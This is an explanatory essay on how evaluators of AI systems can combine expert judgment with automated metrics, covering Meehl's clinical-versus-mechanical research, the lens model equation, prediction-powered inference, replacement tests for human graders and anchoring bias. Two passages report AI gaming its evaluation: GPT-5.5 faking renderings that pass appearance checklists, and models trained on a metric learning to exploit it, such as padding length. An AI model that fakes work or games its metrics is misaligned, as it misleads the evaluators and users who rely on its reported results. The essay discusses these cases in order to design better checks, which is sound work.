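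A short test can create such a gap by luck. If three graders are each right 75% of the time, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will score 90% or better on 20 known-answer items. A score of 90% would give that grader twice the weight of a colleague who scored 75%.

Vote weights can also fail on new material. In Russell and colleagues' first three batches, Expert 3 was right about 172 of 180 articles, tied for second place. With weights based on those batches, Experts 1 and 3 together could have narrowly outvoted the other three. Expert 3 then missed every AI article in the final batch, so the weighted panel would have missed the three that Expert 1 also missed, while a simple majority missed none.

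A simple majority vote is enough when every judge has shown some skill, their abilities look similar and they don't all rely on the same cues. It is also safer when the organiser has few known-answer items or expects the material to change. Weighting the judges is worth the effort when they differ widely in ability and the organiser has enough fresh known-answer items to keep the weights up to date.

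## How to combine expert judgment with formal metrics

An evaluation of a coding agent might produce test results, a rubric score, an automated judge's grade and an engineer's opinion. Someone can look at all of these and form an overall impression, or the organiser can combine them with a formula fixed in advance. Psychologists call the first approach holistic or clinical and the second mechanical, and have compared the two for almost a century.

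### Formulas and overall impressions

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each of 3,000 Illinois prisoners had, and used the count to predict who would succeed on parole. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this simple count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons, and people had not convincingly beaten the formula in any of them.

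*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarises an analysis of 136 studies that compared people with formulas at predicting things such as diagnoses, parole violations and bankruptcies. Grove and others published the full analysis in 2000. They counted a difference in accuracy as decisive if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was decisively more accurate in 64 studies, people were in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. In most of the studies, the people had all the information the formula used, and more.

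A formula that outperforms experts can still depend on their judgment. In one of the early studies, a hospital's staff predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The psychiatrists were correct about 45% of the time, compared with about 81% for a formula that added up 30 ratings, some as impressionistic as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Clinical judgment went into both predictions, but only the psychiatrists also used it to combine the information.

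*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in 25 samples of job applicants, employees and students. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
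| Success in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

For two of the five outcomes, the formula's lead over the experts disappeared under the strictest correction for overfitting. But its lead for job performance was large, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. One reason is that people weigh the same fact differently from one applicant to the next, which usually makes their predictions worse.

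Professionals often reply that they use both a formula and clinical judgment. Grove and Meehl answer that this doesn't help someone who must make a single prediction about a single person. If the two methods give different predictions, the professional has to choose one or use some rule to combine them.

### Facts the formula omits

Meehl himself gave the best-known defence of holistic judgment. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, and nobody could list every fact of this kind in advance.

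AI evaluation also has "broken leg" cases, in which an expert can see a decisive fact that the formal metric leaves out. For example, GPT-5.5 faked renderings in the Remote Labor Index that would pass any checklist about how the pictures look.

In principle, experts are right to override a formula when they know a decisive fact it leaves out, such as a broken leg, but they often think they have such a fact when they don't. If they overrode formulas only when they had one, they would have won far more than 8 of the 136 comparisons, since they usually had extra information. An expert's feeling that a case is special is therefore poor evidence that it is.

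A related defence is that people can adapt when circumstances change and a formula can't. Kuncel and colleagues reply that what makes for good job performance has been stable for decades, and that a formula still works when its weights change unless one switches from positive to negative, which they say nobody has observed in their field. This reply is much weaker for AI, where a new model can turn a good clue, such as text length, into a poor one. But people don't necessarily adapt either. Zhao and colleagues' participants kept relying on length, though four of Russell and colleagues' five experts coped well with articles written to deceive them.

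### The lens model equation

A formula from the 1960s gives a more precise account of when a judge adds something. It belongs to the lens model, in which a judge sees the truth only through a set of cues. Suppose engineers rate programs written by an AI, and the organiser later learns how many bugs users reported in each. The listed cues are the length of the program, the share of tests it passes and the amount of duplicated code. The lens model equation breaks down the correlation r between the ratings and the outcome:

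r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define the terms by fitting two weighted sums of the cues, one to the outcome and one to the judge's ratings:

- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the sum fitted to it. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the listed cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the sum fitted to them. It measures how consistently the judge applies one set of weights.
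- G is the correlation between the two sums. It is high if the judge weighs the cues as they deserve. (The alignment that Zhao and colleagues calculated for Turing tests is a close relative.)
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge's departures from their own usual weights tend to be in the right direction.

The sum fitted to the judge's ratings is a model of the judge, and an organiser can use it in the judge's place. It applies the judge's weights the same way every time, so its correlation with the outcome is G·Re.

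Suppose G, Re and Rs are all .8 and C is 0. The judge scores .8 × .8 × .8 = .51, while the model of the judge scores .8 × .8 = .64. The model scores higher because it applies the judge's policy without the inconsistency. Now suppose C is .4. Each square root is .6, so the second term of the equation adds .4 × .6 × .6 = .14. The judge now scores .66, slightly higher than the model. The two scores are equal when C is about .36.

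C therefore measures valid skill that the weighted cues don't capture. An engineer with a high C might notice that a program will break when two people use it at once, which none of the three cues covers. C can also be positive because the engineer combines the listed cues in a way that a weighted sum can't, for instance by penalizing duplicated code only in long programs.

| G | Re | Rs | C | Judge | Model of the judge | Best weighted sum |
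|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .8 | .8 | .8 | 0 | .51 | .64 | .80 |
| .8 | .8 | .8 | .4 | .66 | .64 | .80 |
| .8 | .4 | .8 | .4 | .48 | .32 | .40 |

The last column shows the score, Re, of the sum fitted directly to the outcome. This sum beats both the judge and the model of the judge when the cues are good, but the organiser needs outcomes to fit it. A model of the judge needs only the judge's past verdicts, so it is attractive for work such as legal memos, where outcomes are scarce. But without outcomes nobody can calculate G or C, so the organiser can't tell whether the model is better than the judge it replaces.

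In the bottom row, the listed cues are poor, and the judge beats every formula that uses them. This may be why the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study ranked legal answers far better by choosing between them than by scoring them on rubrics, a result that otherwise seems to contradict Meehl. Formulas do better than judges when someone has found the right cues, but nobody seems to have found them yet for stories, where the articulability gap is large.

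### How often the model beats the judge

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. On average the judges scored .55 and the models of the judges .64, and the averages of G, Re and Rs were all within .01 of .8. The average C was only .05. The picture changes when the tasks are divided by who did the judging:

| Judges | Tasks | Judge | Model of the judge | C |
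|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | .56 | .67 | .03 |
| Some training | 29 | .59 | .61 | .09 |
| Experts | 27 | .49 | .51 | .17 |

Experts score lower than novices here because they did different, less predictable tasks, so it is more useful to compare scores within each row. Replacing novices with a formula clearly improved scores. Replacing experts helped very little, because their skill at things the formula missed nearly made up for their inconsistency.

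Part of this contrast may come from missing data. Many laboratory papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was 0. That is reasonable for artificial tasks with no hidden cues, but most novices were in laboratory studies, so the assumption makes novices' C look smaller relative to experts'.

They also compared studies by how the judge received the cues. In most studies the judge got them as a list of numbers, and the model's average advantage was .10. Where judges had to find or interpret the cues themselves, it was .05. A professional who grades a slide deck or a floor plan in an AI evaluation also has to find or interpret the cues.

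Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analysed 52 tasks, leaving out studies that gave judges feedback. The model's average advantage was .12 over novices and .03 over experts (95% confidence interval −.07 to .10). They report that the model did better in 42 tasks, but their table shows it doing better in only 35, worse in 11 and the same in six. Four of those six are weather forecasting tasks, where forecasters get prompt feedback and their judgments have little inconsistency for a formula to remove.

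In the 2016 analysis, correcting for measurement error raised the models' average advantage from .07 to .23, on a slightly smaller set of tasks. The corrected figure estimates the advantage they would have with perfect measurements, which organisers don't have. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) also found that the correction makes the models look better.

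A model of the judge is a good replacement for an inconsistent grader who works from a good list of cues. When the grader is a real expert, the model is mainly a way to save money. A modern version, an automated judge trained on an expert's verdicts, is more flexible than a weighted sum because it can pick up features nobody listed, but it will also copy the expert's mistakes.

### Correcting an automated judge with a few expert labels

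An organiser who doesn't want to replace the experts can use them to correct a cheaper judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the standard method, prediction-powered inference, in *Science*, in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) both draw on it. An automated judge scores every output, experts label a random sample, and the organiser calculates

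estimate = automated average on all outputs + average of (expert verdict − automated verdict) on the sample

Suppose the automated judge passes 70% of 50,000 outputs, and its pass rate in the sample is eight percentage points higher than the experts'. The corrected estimate is 70 − 8, or 62%.

Whether this is better than ignoring the automated judge depends on how often it disagrees with the experts. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If experts pass 62% of outputs, the variance of a single expert verdict is .62 × .38 = .24. The correction for a single output is 0 when the two verdicts match and either 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average correction:

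- with 17% disagreement: .17 − .08² = .16
- with 34% disagreement: .34 − .08² = .33

Dividing by the number of labelled outputs gives the variance of the estimate. The automated average adds almost no variance because it covers 50,000 outputs. With 17% disagreement, the method needs about 31% fewer expert labels than using experts alone to reach the same precision. With 34% disagreement, it needs about 42% more, even though the average error is eight points in both cases.

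A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the automated judge a weight w:

estimate = expert average on the sample + w × (automated average on all outputs − automated average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the plain method and a weight of 0 ignores the automated judge. The best weight is the covariance between the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the automated ones. With 34% disagreement, the automated judge passes 21% of outputs that experts fail and fails 13% that they pass, which leaves 49% that both pass. The sums are:

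- covariance: .49 − (.62 × .70) = .056
- variance of automated verdicts: .70 × .30 = .21
- best weight: .056 / .21 = .27
- reduction in variance: .056² / .21 = .015, or about 6% of .24

If the expert and the metric disagree on 17% of outputs, 57.5% of outputs pass both. The covariance is .141, the best weight is .67, and the variance falls by 40%. The table shows how many expert labels each method needs for a standard error of two percentage points.

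| Method | 17% disagreement | 34% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 589 | 589 |
| Plain correction | 409 | 834 |
| Best weight | 352 | 552 |

GDPval's automated judge agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which puts it close to the right-hand column. An automated judge like the one in MKA, with 3.8% disagreement, would save more than 80% of the labels at the same pass rate. An organiser can find out cheaply which case applies by first having experts label about a hundred outputs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a fuller method for deciding how many human labels a study needs.

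The correction works only if the expert-labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being scored. The Remote Labor Index calibrated automated judges on older models and then got badly inflated scores for GPT-5.5, so each new model needs some expert labels. The method also treats the experts' labels as correct, so if the experts all overlook faked renderings, the corrected average will not account for them.

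### Tests for replacing a human judge

Some organisers want to stop using human graders. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether an automated judge can justifiably replace the graders. It needs at least three human graders who have judged the same items. The organiser sets one grader aside and checks, for each item, whether that grader or the automated judge is closer to the remaining graders' judgements. The closer one gets credit, or both do if they tie. The organiser repeats this for every grader.

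Calderon and colleagues allow the automated judge to do slightly worse than a human grader because it is cheaper. They suggest a margin of .2 when the graders are experts and .1 when they are crowdworkers. Suppose the automated judge gets credit on 80 of 100 items and Farah on 88. Its rate of .80 is above .88 − .2 = .68, so it beats Farah if a significance test confirms the result. The automated judge passes if it beats at least half of the graders in this way.

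Comparing a program with an individual person is better than requiring a fixed level of agreement, which even the experts might be unable to reach. But the basic test has a serious weakness when most items get the same verdict. Suppose every grader approves 90% of answers. A program that approves everything agrees with Farah on at least 90 of 100 answers and gets credit for all of those. Farah can get credit for at most 100, so the difference is at most .10. That is well inside the margin for experts, so the program passes the test without reading anything. Using equal numbers of good and bad answers would prevent this.

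The test also becomes easier to pass as the graders become less reliable. If they agree no more often than chance, as TASTE's researchers nearly did before discussion, a program that guesses will match each of them about as well as they match each other. Passing then shows only that the program is no worse than an unreliable panel, so an organiser should establish that the graders are worth imitating before testing whether a program can replace them.

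Even a valid pass supports using an LLM judge in place of only one human grader, rather than the whole panel, and only for the kind of output tested. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends substitution only where the stakes are low and the thing measured is well defined. It keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

### Judges who see the score first

Every method so far assumes that experts reach their verdicts independently. Many evaluation tools instead show a person the automated judge's score and ask for corrections. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* objects that people will anchor on the score, starting from it and adjusting too little.

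Decent experimental evidence supports this. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label texts with or without a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels strongly towards the model's. Language models then appeared to perform better when evaluated with the assisted labels.

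Those were crowdworkers. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 27 radiologists, suggests that experience helps experts resist wrong suggestions but isn't enough. The radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Published evidence on experts who grade AI output after seeing a metric is still limited, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better than the radiologists.

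Earlier scores can also bias automated judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic et al., 2026) found across 192,000 evaluations that including an earlier score in the material was enough to move a model's rating towards it.

Anchoring is especially damaging to prediction-powered inference. If experts see the automated verdicts first and accept half of the verdicts they would otherwise have rejected, measured disagreement falls from 34% to 17% and the average correction falls from eight points to four. The estimate becomes 66% instead of 62%, and it looks more precise. Experts should therefore record a verdict before they see any score. If they want to revise it after seeing the score, the organiser can keep both versions.

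### What optimisation does to a metric

A metric that tracks expert judgment well today may stop doing so once developers use it to choose or train models. Some of this happens even if nobody games the metric. Suppose a metric and the experts' ratings have a correlation of .8 over all outputs, with both following a normal curve. Among the 10% of outputs with the highest metric scores, which is the range a developer works in when choosing between strong models, the correlation is only about .48. It is lower because these outputs differ less in quality, so the metric's errors account for more of the remaining differences.

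Training a model on the metric causes a further problem because it rewards anything that raises the score. If graders' ratings rise with length because thorough answers tend to be long, the model can learn to write long answers that aren't thorough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and then optimised a language model to score well on the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell. Real experts might notice some tricks that the gold model missed, or fall for others, but the reason for the divergence doesn't depend on the kind of judge being imitated.

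Agreement between several metrics is weak evidence that they are right. *WHO PREFERS STRUCTURED REASONING?* (2026) tested a set of prompts that makes a language model look for hidden assumptions and missing evidence when it summarises research. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the resulting reports 15.6% to 32.0% higher than reports from a single prompt, and judges built on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also preferred them. Four domain experts, who didn't know which report was which, were split. Four experts are too few to settle which method is better, but three automated judges from different companies could easily share a bias toward visible structure.

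The practical defence is to collect new expert labels after each round of optimisation and keep them out of training. In the earlier example, a rise in disagreement from 17% to 34% would cut the saving in expert labels from 40% to 6%. An organiser who measured agreement only once, before training, would miss the change and keep trusting the metric.

### Four roles for the expert

An organiser can give the same expert very different jobs:

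| Role | What the expert does | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Labels a random sample, which corrects the metric's average | Many outputs and a reasonably good metric | Doesn't correct individual verdicts |
| One input | Gives a rating that a formula combines with other scores | Known outcomes to set the weights | The weights go out of date |
| Veto | Overrides the metric in individual cases | Rare, serious failures | Too many overrides |
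| Finder of new criteria | Looks for what the metric misses | New models and new kinds of task | Produces no score |

Using experts as an anchor is the safest default for comparing models, because the estimate stays tied to expert opinion even if the automated judge is poor. This approach doesn't help someone decide about a single output.

As one input, an expert can be valuable without being more accurate than the metric. Suppose the metric's correlation with later outcomes is a = .6, the expert's is b = .5, and the correlation between their scores is c. The best weighted sum of the two has the correlation

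R = √((a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²))

If c is .4, R is .66, a useful improvement on the metric's .60. If c is .7, R is .61 and the expert adds almost nothing. An organiser should therefore look for experts who notice what the metric doesn't measure, rather than those whose judgments match it most closely. If there are no outcomes to fit the weights to, Kuncel and colleagues suggest basing the weights on earlier research or several experts' pooled opinions, then applying them consistently.

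An expert veto suits "broken-leg" cases, in which the expert notices a decisive fact that the metric doesn't account for, but it is less useful when the metric passes few bad outputs. Suppose an expert catches three-quarters of the bad outputs that a metric passes and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones. If 200 of 1,000 passed outputs are bad, the expert vetoes 150 bad and 80 good ones. If only 20 are bad, the same expert vetoes 15 bad and 98 good ones, so most of the vetoes are mistakes. This error rate may be acceptable for a model that could leak medical records but wasteful for one that formats slides. Requiring the expert to name a specific, checkable fact, such as a file that doesn't match its rendering, should reduce the mistaken vetoes. To keep the metric's verdict from influencing the expert, the organiser can mix in some outputs that the metric failed and not tell the expert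 which is which. This also reveals good outputs that the metric rejected, which a veto alone can't restore.

Finding new criteria makes the most of whatever skill C measures. The organiser picks outputs where the experts' blind verdicts differ most from the metric, asks the experts about them, and turns their answers into a candidate check. The organiser then tests the check on fresh outputs and keeps it only if it brings the metric closer to the experts' verdicts or to known outcomes. A check that compares renderings with the 3D file could start this way. Software could then run it on every project while the experts look for what it still misses. Experts are unlikely to be the only useful source of criteria, and Szymanski and colleagues recommend giving experts, ordinary users and language models different parts in writing them.
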